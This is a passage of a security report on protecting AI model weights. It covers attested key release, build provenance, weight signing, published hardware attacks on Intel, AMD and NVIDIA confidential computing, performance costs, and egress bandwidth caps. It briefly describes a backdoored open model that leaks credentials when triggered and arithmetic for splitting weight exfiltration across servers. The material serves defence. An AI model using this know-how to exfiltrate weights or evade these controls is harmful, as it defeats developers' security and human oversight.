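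A token valid for five minutes could still work four minutes after the developer withdrew approval of a machine, which may be too long for weights. The serving program needs the key only when it starts, so a fresh check each time adds little work.

### Releasing the key for the one-terabyte model

A developer may want a cloud partner to serve its model without letting the partner's staff read it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, sets out the steps for doing this. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a 2026 reference architecture, gives much the same steps for a virtual machine with GPUs.

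The developer first builds and signs an image, the complete set of files from which the virtual machine starts. It encrypts the weights with a data key, puts the outer key in a key management system, and writes the conditions for release. Then it sends the encrypted terabyte to the partner's storage. The partner can copy, move or lose the file, but cannot read it. Loading the model takes eight steps:

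1. The partner starts the virtual machine from the developer's image, and the processor measures it.
2. The loading program inside creates a one-time pair of keys in protected memory and asks the key broker for the data key.
3. The verifier sends a fresh nonce.
4. The processor signs a report that covers the measurements, the nonce and the public half of the one-time pair. The GPUs sign evidence tied to the same nonce.
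5. The verifier traces the signatures back to the manufacturers and compares the evidence with the reference values. It rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in an unapproved state.
6. The broker checks the requester's identity, the verifier's result and the developer's conditions. If all are in order, it encrypts the data key with the one-time public key and sends it.
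7. The virtual machine recovers the data key with the one-time private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.
8. It passes the weights to the GPUs through an encrypted channel and starts answering customers.

The one-time keys are needed because every message passes through the partner's machine. An administrator there could intercept the request and substitute their own public key, but the signed report would still contain the original, so the broker would refuse the request. An administrator who recorded the broker's reply could not decrypt the data key in it, because only the virtual machine can.

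Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the last step, in which the processor encrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them in a region of its memory that hardware barriers close to the rest of the machine. A developer can also attach an ordinary GPU to a protected virtual machine, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach is not "airtight".

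Four of the highest-memory current GPUs would have just enough memory to hold the whole model. A server with eight H100s, older NVIDIA chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, would not, so the developer would have to split the model across at least two machines. Each machine would need to pass attestation, and data from the computation would travel between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the security of links between accelerators outside the scope of their paper.

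The eight steps do not involve any employee's account. The broker refuses a researcher who has a valid password, a hardware security key and a healthy laptop, because the laptop cannot produce the required evidence. It also refuses a thief who takes over the researcher's account.

The encrypted copy still needs some protection, because a thief can store it and wait for someone to leak the key or find a weakness in the encryption. Attested release doesn't protect copies that never went through it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only inference, and they note that a model normally exists in readable form outside any TEE when training ends. They suggest either destroying those readable copies as soon as the encrypted one is ready or doing the final training inside a TEE. For the example model, destroying the copies would mean finding every checkpoint that the training machines wrote to their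 own disks.

### Where the approved fingerprints come from

The verifier can't learn what software does from its fingerprint, such as 15 in the toy example. Someone has to connect the fingerprint to code that a competent person has read and judged safe.

Proving what software is asking for the weights starts with its source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone with a stake in the system be able to audit that code, whether it is jointly owned or published. The software image should contain no secrets, because anyone who has it can extract them. The two organizations also advise writing the loading program to work with many different models, so that it needs fewer changes and each change can get more attention.

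Machines run a compiled version of the source, and whoever compiles it can add code that a reader of the source won't see. The XZ Utils attackers exploited a similar gap between the public source and the released package. A reproducible build closes this gap by producing exactly the same bytes every time from the same source, so the partner and the developer can each build the image and compare hashes. Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp in the file. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. If a team can't manage that, it can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, but this takes more skill and leaves more room for error.

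The image also contains other people's software, including an operating system, a language interpreter and numerical libraries. A backdoor in any of them would run beside the weights, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the loader requires. The tools that build the image need the same care. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk that showed a vendor's build tools for protected programs downloading over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could insert malware.

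For each program it builds, the build system signs a provenance record of the source it used and the steps it ran. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework for grading this process. Build level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to protect the signing from the people who start the builds.

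Google enforces a related rule with Binary Authorization for Borg, the release check mentioned earlier, which lets it block programs from running unless they come from reviewed code. Borg is the software that assigns programs to machines in Google's data centers. Google can rely on this check because it runs the machines. A partner's administrators could switch the check off on their own machines, so the developer also needs evidence from the hardware.

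The developer puts the approved fingerprints on an allow-list. It can list the exact hash of each version or accept any version that carries the developer's signature. Exact hashes take more work, since every update needs a new entry. Accepting signatures is easier, but anyone who steals the signing key can approve their own software.

Some fingerprints have to come from suppliers. The *Architecture Overview* from NVIDIA describes a service that provides signed "golden" measurements for NVIDIA's components, which the verifier compares with the GPU's evidence. The IETF draft *CoRIM* (2026) proposes a common format in which manufacturers, distributors and device owners could publish such values. Cohere publishes its own approved measurements as signed releases, records the signatures in a public log, and builds its code reproducibly from open source. A customer can rebuild the software and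 check that the hashes match. If Cohere approved a special version for one customer, the log would contain a trace of it.

### Whoever can get code approved

Attested key release moves trust from the people who log in to the people who can get code approved. Instead of requesting access, an engineer who wants the weights can submit a change to the serving program that sends a few weights out with each answer, get it through review, and wait for the normal release process to install it on every serving machine. Attestation still passes, because the machines are running approved software.

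Besides reviewers, several groups can produce an approval or get around the need for one:

- people who control the build system;
- holders of the signing keys;
- administrators of the allow-list and the key-release conditions;
- suppliers of the software in the image;
- the chip manufacturers.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious image from the model provider and a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its architecture doesn't protect against.

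The exchange is still worthwhile for serving, because far fewer people can change the approved code than can log in to a large company's systems. Approvals also happen in advance, in working hours, and leave a record that others can examine. But one bad approval reaches every machine that runs the software. Two-party review of code changes, described in the previous section, therefore protects more than two-party review of a single request.

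The administrators of the key management system have the shortest path to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps both its encrypted weights and its keys with Amazon's cloud service. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there can find the weights and their key, then edit the key's policy to let themselves decrypt the weights without using a TEE.

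The paper considers three places for the key management system:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud partner's own key service | Simple, and may support attestation already | The partner, or a thief with the developer's cloud account, can change the policy |
| A machine the developer owns | The partner can't edit the policy | The developer has to build the service securely and connect it over an outside network |
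| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, and some TEEs have nowhere to keep a key after a restart |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 in effect call for the key management system to be inside the TEE. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping that system offline until it is needed. That could suit an evaluation that runs twice a month, but a commercial service that restarts machines every night would need the system online nearly all the time.

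The scheme suits research less well than serving. An activation tool with a fixed set of operations can have its fingerprint on the allow-list. An interpretability researcher who writes new code every day would need either a new approval each time or an approved environment that runs any code the researcher writes. In the second case, attestation proves that the weights are in a genuine TEE running the approved environment, but this gives little protection against the researcher.

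### Signing the weights file

Developers can also sign the weights. This is a separate control from attested key release, though the software industry often calls a signed statement about a file an "attestation" even if no hardware is involved.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a single list of hashes instead of signing each of a model's files separately. Separate signatures would let someone combine genuine files from different versions. The list also speeds up checking because pieces of the model can be hashed in parallel. If one processor core hashes two gigabytes per second, it takes about eight minutes to hash a terabyte. With the terabyte split into 100 pieces, 100 cores can hash it in five seconds if storage can keep up.

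The signature can cover integrity claims, which tie the model to a particular hash, and provenance claims, which describe how the developer produced it. CoSAI also allows claims about the model's properties, such as a test score. Whether any of these claims is true depends on the signer.

Signing is mainly used to detect tampering. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in a published Alibaba model. When triggered inside a coding tool, the model leaked the project's credentials. In a separate experiment, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters, which would be 200 million weights in a trillion-parameter model. Ordinary tests could miss a change that small, but a signature check would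 reveal it. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a model's origin before testing its behavior, since testing can establish only "how it behaves".

CoSAI points out that if the developer signs the model only at publication, an insider could alter it between the end of training and the signing, and the signature would certify the altered version. Also signing it at the end of training covers that interval.

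Signing a weight file doesn't keep it secret. A thief who steals the signed file can still read and run it, and can even use the signature to prove to a buyer that the weights are genuine. Encryption keeps the file secret but doesn't by itself establish who made it.

The two controls support each other inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that reads the weights could let an attacker take over the TEE. An attacker who can't get their own program approved might instead supply a malicious weights file that exploits such a bug. If the loader checks the developer's signature before it interprets the file, it rejects the malicious file before the bug can be exploited.

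### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open specification for attested key release called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for developers that send weights to machines they don't control, such as a customer's own data center. The developer signs the conditions under which its weights may be decrypted, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves it meets those conditions. OPAQUE's chief platform officer said the specification "protects the model from the customer", unlike existing products, which protect the customer from the model.

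Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes an exchange close to the eight steps above. The protected program requests a single-use challenge from the key broker. Evidence from the processor, and from the GPU where the conditions require it, ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running program and a key for the reply. The broker checks the certificates, signatures and revocation status, and whether the evidence is fresh. If everything matches, it encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can read it. Otherwise, it releases nothing.

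OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also built its software kit twice, independently, and got identical output across 5,948 files. This helps people check that the kit matches its source, but any mistakes would be in both builds.

The public version comes with 91 test cases that check the logic of the exchange, such as whether the software refuses when it should. The tests use synthetic certificate roots instead of the manufacturers' real ones, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Software that passes all 91 could therefore still accept a forged GPU report or misread a real certificate from AMD. The quick demonstration is even less realistic, since it runs the broker and the protected program as one ordinary Python process with made-up evidence and a placeholder key.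 Help Net Security concludes that confirming the hardware takes a separate test on the machine the developer plans to use.

The tests are still useful because errors in the logic are common and a shared set of cases makes them easier to find. But passing the conformance suite is evidence about a program, and a developer about to send a trillion weights to a customer needs to know about the machine that will receive them.

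The developer can also withdraw access later if the conditions change, which can stop the next release of the key. A machine that already has the weights in memory keeps them until it shuts down or its software erases them, so withdrawal works on a running model only if the software responds to it.

### Approved code with a flaw

Suppose the serving program accepts images from customers, and the library that reads them has a bug. An attacker with an ordinary customer account uploads an image that makes the library run the attacker's code inside the virtual machine, which also holds the decrypted weights.

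Attestation doesn't detect this attack. If the verifier asks for fresh evidence, the processor signs the same measurements as before, because the virtual machine did start from the approved image. The attacker didn't need a researcher's account, a second approver or the partner's help. Every serving machine runs the same image, so the same picture works on all of them. The protection around the virtual machine also helps the attacker, because the partner's monitoring tools can't see inside it.

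Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that hostile input can come from the network as well as from customers, because someone who controls the host machine can fake the network replies that the program reads. An attacker could therefore exploit a bug in the code that contacts the key broker or looks up an address, just as they could exploit one in the picture library.

Attested key release helps a little because the developer must specify exactly what is in the image, which makes unnecessary software easier to find and remove. The image also has a fixed outbound route, and a short list of permitted destinations makes it harder to send out a terabyte of data. Limits on outgoing data, covered in a later section, matter most in this case because the attacker has already passed every identity check.

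After finding the bug, the developer fixes the code, approves a new image, restarts the machines and removes the old fingerprint from the allow-list. The last step is easy to forget because the system works without it. If the old fingerprint stays on the list, an attacker who controls one of the partner's machines can start the flawed image, receive the key and use the known bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". If a developer releases a new version every week and never removes an old one, 52 versions can get the key after a year, and the attacker needs a serious flaw in only one of them.

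### An honest program on a hostile machine

Now suppose that the program has no flaws, but the owner of the machine wants the weights. The owner could be a customer who runs the model on site, or a partner's administrator. Attestation is much better suited to this case, as the owner's options show:

| What the owner tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Changes the image | The measurement differs and the broker refuses |
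| Starts the approved image in a debugging mode that exposes its memory | The evidence reveals the mode, and a correctly written policy refuses |
| Sends a recorded report from an honest machine | The nonce is wrong |
| Reads the memory from the host's operating system | The processor blocks it |
| Feeds the program false settings or network replies | The measurements stay the same, so the program has to defend itself |
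| Refuses to run the program | The service stops, but the weights stay secret |
| Extracts the signing key from the chip | The owner can sign a false report that passes every check |

Extracting the signing key from the hardware defeats the whole arrangement. The verifier relies on a signature, and Help Net Security points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorized or was extracted by an attacker. The owner could run their own program on an unprotected computer, sign a report claiming that the program is the approved image in a sound TEE, and receive the data key. One extracted signing key may be enough to get the complete model, since the broker sends the same data key to every machine that loads the same encrypted file.

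A list of permitted machines stops an attacker from buying any genuine chip, taking it apart at leisure and using its key to request the weights. The attacker would need the key from a machine on the list. Birkholz and colleagues suggest a similar restriction because physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. A device may therefore deserve more trust on your own premises than in someone else's building.

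NVIDIA presents its architecture as a way to deploy proprietary models in environments that the customer controls, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as using the technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. But NVIDIA's documentation puts most physical attacks out of scope and says that the machines should be in physically secure data centers. That fits awkwardly with deployment at a customer's site, because the customer decides who may enter the building and is one of the parties from whom the developer wants to keep the weights. Encryption and attestation stop the customer's ordinary administrators, but whether they stop a customer with a laboratory and a few spare chips depends on how well the hardware resists physical attack.

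## How far the hardware can be trusted

Attested key release relies on the processor to keep its signing key secret and to stop attackers from reading its protected memory. An attacker who extracts the signing key can pass every check. One who can read the protected memory doesn't need a false report, because a genuine machine has already decrypted the weights there. In 2025 and 2026, researchers carried out both attacks on commercial processors, twice with devices that cost less than $200.

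### Attackers inside and outside the threat model

A vendor's threat model describes the attackers that its product is meant to withstand. The most important products for protecting weights are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolate a whole virtual machine from the rest of the server. Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate part of a single program.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the AMD product, sets out what its users have to take on trust:

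- AMD's manufacturing process put no backdoor in the silicon;
- AMD keeps its root keys safe and gives out authentic certificates;
- the firmware of the security processor, a separate processor inside the chip, has no exploitable flaws;
- the cryptographic algorithms are sound.

Users don't have to trust anything else in the cloud, including the partner's administrators, operating system and hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines). However, AMD doesn't count attackers who have physical possession of the running machine and specialized equipment among the threats it covers, and Intel and NVIDIA set much the same limit. The vendors therefore try to stop an administrator who attacks through software, but not a technician with specialized equipment who opens the machine, even though both may work for the partner.

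Some descriptions of hardware enclaves leave out their vulnerability to physical attack. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, repeats a claim by the company Vaultody that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but published attacks contradict this.

### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Protected memory should give three guarantees. Confidentiality means that outsiders can't read the data, integrity means that they can't change it, and freshness means that the processor always gets the latest version. Researchers have found failures of all three on servers where an attacker could attach a small device to the memory.

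Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used an attack called WireTap to expose data that SGX protects, including attestation keys, on Intel servers with older DDR4 memory. In October 2025, they extended the attack to newer DDR5 memory under the name TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 server processors as affected, and AMD confirmed that the attack also works against its own encrypted memory. According to SecurityWeek, the attack device costs under $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts.

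TEE.fail matters for weights because NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU. The researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation". A developer could therefore send the data key to a machine whose GPU evidence passes every check but whose protection doesn't work.

Battering RAM, an attack published in September 2025 by a team led by KU Leuven with members from the universities of Birmingham and Lübeck, lets an attacker read and change memory that SGX protects. It also threatens the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines under SEV-SNP. KU Leuven says the device it uses costs less than 50 euros. The attack succeeded on servers with the software fixes that Intel and AMD had released in response to BadRAM, which the same group published in 2024. As part of those fixes, AMD's firmware checks for BadRAM's kind of tampering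 when a server starts and includes the result in the attestation report.

Researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google demonstrated a failure of freshness in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can make a server's processor accept old data as current. The processor does not detect this because old data still decrypts correctly, and the attack works without a bug in the software inside the virtual machine. On TDX, the researchers took full control of a protected virtual machine and forged attestation reports. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attacker needs control of the server's software, brief access to the machine and a device that costs under $200.

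Vendors deliberately left the freshness guarantee out of server chips so they could protect all of a cloud server's large memory with acceptable overhead. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on mitigating physical attacks, notes that the consumer version of SGX resisted attacks like TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Protecting servers against these attacks would require changing the encryption circuits inside the processor, so vendors can't fix the chips that developers and cloud partners have already bought.

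### What the vendors replied

Intel and AMD confirmed the findings but declined to treat them as flaws. Intel said its 2021 documentation had already put such attacks outside the protection SGX offers, and it did not plan to issue an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In its notices on Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) and TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies said DDRop also falls outside their threat models. NVIDIA acknowledged TEE.fail, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

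AMD sometimes patches flaws that fall outside its threat model. In December 2025 it released firmware updates for a flaw in its security processor that an attacker could exploit only with physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the updates "defense-in-depth" measures. The company seems willing to fix such flaws when a firmware update is enough.

The vendors' position is defensible for servers in a well-guarded building, because an attacker has to install the device on the machine itself. *TEE Anchor* points out that a cloud provider's data center resists these attacks better than an ordinary site. Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to consider how well the platform's owner protects it physically, and says owners can use their platform certificates to show which machines they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization endorse particular machines.

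Zero trust gives a request no credit for the network it comes from, but if a developer follows this advice, the key broker's decisions have to depend partly on the building a request comes from and the people who can open the servers there. This is tolerable when the cloud partner has strict guards, a contract and a reputation to lose, but much less so at the site of a customer the developer doesn't trust.

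### Attacks that need only software

An attack by software alone breaks the promise that the vendors do make. Researchers published several against AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026:

| Attack | Published | What a malicious host can do |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | Run its own code inside a protected virtual machine |
| Fabricked | April | Read protected memory and forge attestation reports |
| Mior | November | Read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports |
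| Skyfall | November | Read data inside a protected virtual machine |

The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that StackWarp, found by the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. ETH Zurich researchers found Fabricked and Mior. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked used the server's start-up firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted because cloud providers control it. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own account, describes a second failure in the same part of the chip. A Mior attacker must control both the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, as a cloud partner does.

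AMD accepted that these attacks exploit vulnerabilities in its products. It patched Fabricked, and its own firmware for Mior and processor update for Skyfall are dated August 12, 2026. Customers also need an update from their server's manufacturer. AMD planned to send manufacturers the Skyfall firmware in November and the Mior firmware in December, so some servers were probably still vulnerable when the attacks became public.

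The partner has to install these updates, and a partner who wants to read the weights has a reason not to. The developer can set the key broker to refuse machines with old firmware, but this works only if the attestation report states the version truthfully. To prevent false reports, AMD gives each SEV-SNP chip a signing key that changes with its firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that this protection fails on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, code-named Milan. An attacker who can run code in outdated firmware can extract the secret behind the signing keys without touching the hardware. A report from a Milan server is therefore weak evidence that its firmware is current, and a careful developer would stop permitting that generation.

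The software attacks in the table all target AMD, but that is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer, because researchers choose which hardware to attack. DDRop also did more damage on Intel's TDX than on AMD's SEV-SNP.

### What the draft SL5 standard finds missing

While a model is running, most of its weights are in GPU memory. According to *CloakLM*, NVIDIA's GPUs store them there unencrypted even in confidential mode, behind a barrier that controls which code may read them. Encrypting that memory would slow down every calculation, so the protection of weights in use depends mostly on the barrier.

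Thiergart and colleagues identify several ways such chips fall short of what they want at SL5. In Blackwell, the generation of NVIDIA GPUs that includes the B200 and B300, the barrier and the checks on code depend on the protected environment of the server's processor, so an attacker who compromises the processor can then attack the GPU. Thiergart and colleagues want the GPU to be a separate security domain, with its own identity, key storage and control over who may read its memory, so that a compromised processor can't override it.

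Tamper protection is also weak, since commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Chips have to compute on unencrypted data, so the draft calls for protection around the signing key, the computing cores and anywhere else that holds unencrypted data. A chip might detect that someone has opened it and erase its contents. Erasure suits weights well because the encrypted file is still in storage, so after a false alarm the developer only has to reload it.

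The remaining gap is that permitted operations can be harmful in combination. Suppose one step of an approved program copies data within the GPU's memory and another sends out a finished answer. Each step is safe in its usual place, but a hostile processor that can choose the order might copy a block of weights to where the answer belongs and then run the sending step. Attestation would still correctly show that the GPU ran only approved steps.

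Thiergart and colleagues consider two answers promising. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, doesn't trust the server's processor and has the accelerator's firmware check that steps run in an approved order. Alternatively, the developer can join many small steps into one larger program, called a fused kernel, and verify that it cannot leak data by itself or together with others. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but the developer has to do more work and verify each new fused kernel, which would be difficult for an interpretability researcher who changes an experiment every day.

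The hardware features take years to develop, and chip makers decide on them early, when planning a chip's architecture. A developer who asks for them later has to wait for another generation of chips. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so those requests are already urgent. They leave open whether suitable chips will arrive in time and whether checks on the order of operations can work for training, serving and interpretability.

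The developer also has to trust the partner to manage the connections between GPUs. In a server with eight B300s, switches carry data from one GPU to another, and software on the partner's side decides which GPUs can communicate. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that a customer can check the virtual machine and each GPU, but not this software or its routing settings.

Outsiders also struggle to check the GPU protection itself. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) describe it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and they had to reconstruct how it works. The lack of published software-only attacks on it may therefore reflect how hard it is to study.

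### What the protection costs in speed

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8 percent of normal speed on a B300. The delays come from moving data. The GPU can't read a protected virtual machine's memory directly, so each transfer passes through an encrypted staging area, which adds a fixed setup delay. Traffic between GPUs is encrypted too.

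Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without protection on one server with eight B200s and an Intel processor. Their results and Yin and Wang's differ widely from one workload to another. In the table, "tokens in" is the length of the user's text and "tokens out" the length of the answer:

| Work | GPUs | Conditions | Cost of protection |
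|---|---|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 B200 | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% less output |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | Same | About 3% less output |
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 B200 | Up to 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Under 1% less output |
| Serving Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 64 requests at once | 39% less output |
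| Serving Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 1 B300 | 128 requests at once, about 1,000 tokens in and out | 26% less output |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200 | Parameters split across all eight GPUs | Each step takes 13% longer |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | Same | Each step takes 24% longer |

A developer that needs 100 servers without protection would need about 103 with a 3 percent loss of throughput and about 135 with a 26 percent loss. Most of the difference comes from software. Standard serving programs make many small transfers and rely on overlapping them, which confidential mode prevents. Yin and Wang changed one scheduling setting and raised Qwen3.6-27B's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, recovering 57 percent of the loss from the unprotected rate of 4,522.

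The loss also depends on the length of the answers. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048 tokens. Most of the encrypted traffic between GPUs that slows the work occurs while the model reads the question, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary by about two percentage points between runs.

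Faster GPUs can lose a larger share of their performance, because they speed up the calculation but not the encrypted transfers. Yin and Wang found that a serving program lost about 10 percent on NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 and about 26 percent on the much faster B300.

Confidential mode slows weight loading the most, and the serving program has to reload the weights after every crash. On a B300 in confidential mode, the default software took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, whose file is 59 gibibytes. Yin and Wang's loader, which spreads the transfers over several secure channels, took 8.4 seconds. If four B300s each loaded a quarter of the example model at these rates, loading would take about 19 minutes with the default software and about 33 seconds with Yin and Wang's loader.

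Both pairs of authors work for companies with an interest in confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. The comparisons are informative because each team ran the same work with the protection on and off. But the results are weak evidence about frontier training, which uses thousands of GPUs. Neither team measured traffic between servers. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network card, so the data must go through the CPUs.

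The servers in both studies had Intel Xeon 6 processors, which Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. The protection that causes the 1.5 to 3 percent loss therefore works against the partner's administrators, but much less well against someone who can open the server.

### Secure weight modules

Some security experts want hardware built specifically for weights. A secure weight module would be a tamper-resistant device that holds a model's weights and guards them against theft or misuse. It would resemble the hardware security modules that banks and certificate authorities use for cryptographic keys, which sign or decrypt on request but never release the key. A weight module could similarly answer questions without releasing the weights.

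Nobody can buy a ready-made tamper-detecting module for the example model. A cryptographic key is 32 bytes and takes little computation to use, whereas the model is a terabyte and needs several of the most powerful chips available. The module would have to enclose those chips, power and cool them, and still detect someone drilling into the case. Technicians could not open it for an ordinary repair, so one faulty part might mean replacing the whole module.

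Gekker and colleagues report that the experts they consulted ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth among the most important areas of work in AI security, and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. Neither was among the six areas the experts considered most cost-effective, which is consistent with the long and expensive development that new hardware needs.

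A module would close the route through the server's memory, which most of the attacks above exploit. It would still return answers to anyone whose request it accepted, so it wouldn't have stopped the contractors who reached Mythos Preview with an API key. It would also need protection against harmful combinations of operations, because a module that runs any code its host sends could be made to output its weights.

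### Replacing the signature algorithm

Attestation also depends on the security of the signature algorithm. AMD signs its SEV-SNP reports with ECDSA P-384, a public-key algorithm, and the verifier assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. If that assumption failed, an attacker could produce a valid report without having a device, exploiting a bug or stealing a key.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it isn't clear from the announcement whether attestation signatures are affected, but it is a good reason to make the signature algorithms replaceable. A developer can build its verifier and key broker to accept new algorithms and reject old ones. The chips are harder to change because their signing keys and earliest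 start-up code may be fixed at manufacture. If so, a new algorithm requires new hardware, and a developer should ask about this before buying the chips.

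## Limiting what can leave when every check has passed

An attacker who takes over the serving program through the bug in its image library needs no further permission, because the program still runs approved software on an approved machine and already holds the decrypted weights. The attacker only has to get the terabyte of weights out.

Authorization determines who may read the weights, but not where the data goes afterward. In NIST's catalogue, control AC-3 (access enforcement) covers who may read them. AC-4 (information flow enforcement) regulates where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information", as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings*.

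A company can meet AC-3 without controlling what happens to the weights after access is granted. NIST notes that under discretionary access control, one variant of AC-3, nothing prevents a principal with access to information from passing it on. Mandatory access control is stricter because a central policy forbids anyone who has read the information from giving it to unauthorized recipients. An administrator could use it to stop every program that reads the weights from sending data to the internet. But the serving program has to send outside users outputs computed from the weights, so it would need an exemption, which NIST allows for chosen principals. The company therefore has to limit how much the program can send and check what it sends.

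### Egress caps

An egress cap is an enforced limit on how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying a terabyte of weights at one megabit per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The cap also limits legitimate output. The last column below assumes two bytes per token, which is a rough figure because two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens and many models have larger vocabularies.

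| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | Room for ordinary output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 62.5 million tokens per second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 6.25 million tokens per second |
| 16 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 1 million tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 62,500 tokens per second |
| 0.25 megabits per second | About a year | 15,600 tokens per second |

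A thief who first compresses the weights to four bits each halves all the times in the second column.

Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls in May 2025 and described them as more experimental than its other new measures. An early benefit was that engineers had to learn how data was leaving the company's internal systems before they could limit it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would have great difficulty finishing a copy before the security team noticed. A cap like this gives the security team time to detect a theft, but even 93 days is of little use without monitoring.

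In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose a cap on outbound data that works even if nobody detects the theft. Hardware at the boundary enforces the cap, so an attacker who controls every server inside the boundary still can't raise it. The developer sets the cap based on the size of the model and how long a theft should take.

The cap has to apply to the total data leaving the environment. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and has each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server were allowed one megabit per second, the attacker would have ten gigabits per second in total and could finish in about 13 minutes.

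Bandwidth caps give almost no protection to small secrets. The data key that decrypts the weights is 32 bytes, which crosses a one-megabit-per-second connection in a fraction of a millisecond. If a cloud partner stores the terabyte of encrypted weights, an attacker inside the serving program who can also copy the partner's file only needs to send out the key. The developer therefore has to keep the encrypted file behind the cap too, or treat a leaked data key as a leaked model.

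A popular service is harder to protect with a cap on outgoing data. If it sends customers a million tokens per second, its normal output amounts to a terabyte in under six days. A cap that serves all its paying customers must allow at least 16 megabits per second, which is enough to let the whole model out within a week.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and that a developer needs other controls if it isn't. They also suggest ways to reduce the output, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or moving systems that use a lot of data inside the boundary. A research group that wants one conclusion from a million tokens of analysis could use all of these. A chatbot company could use the first, but it would still have to send the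 answers to its customers.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

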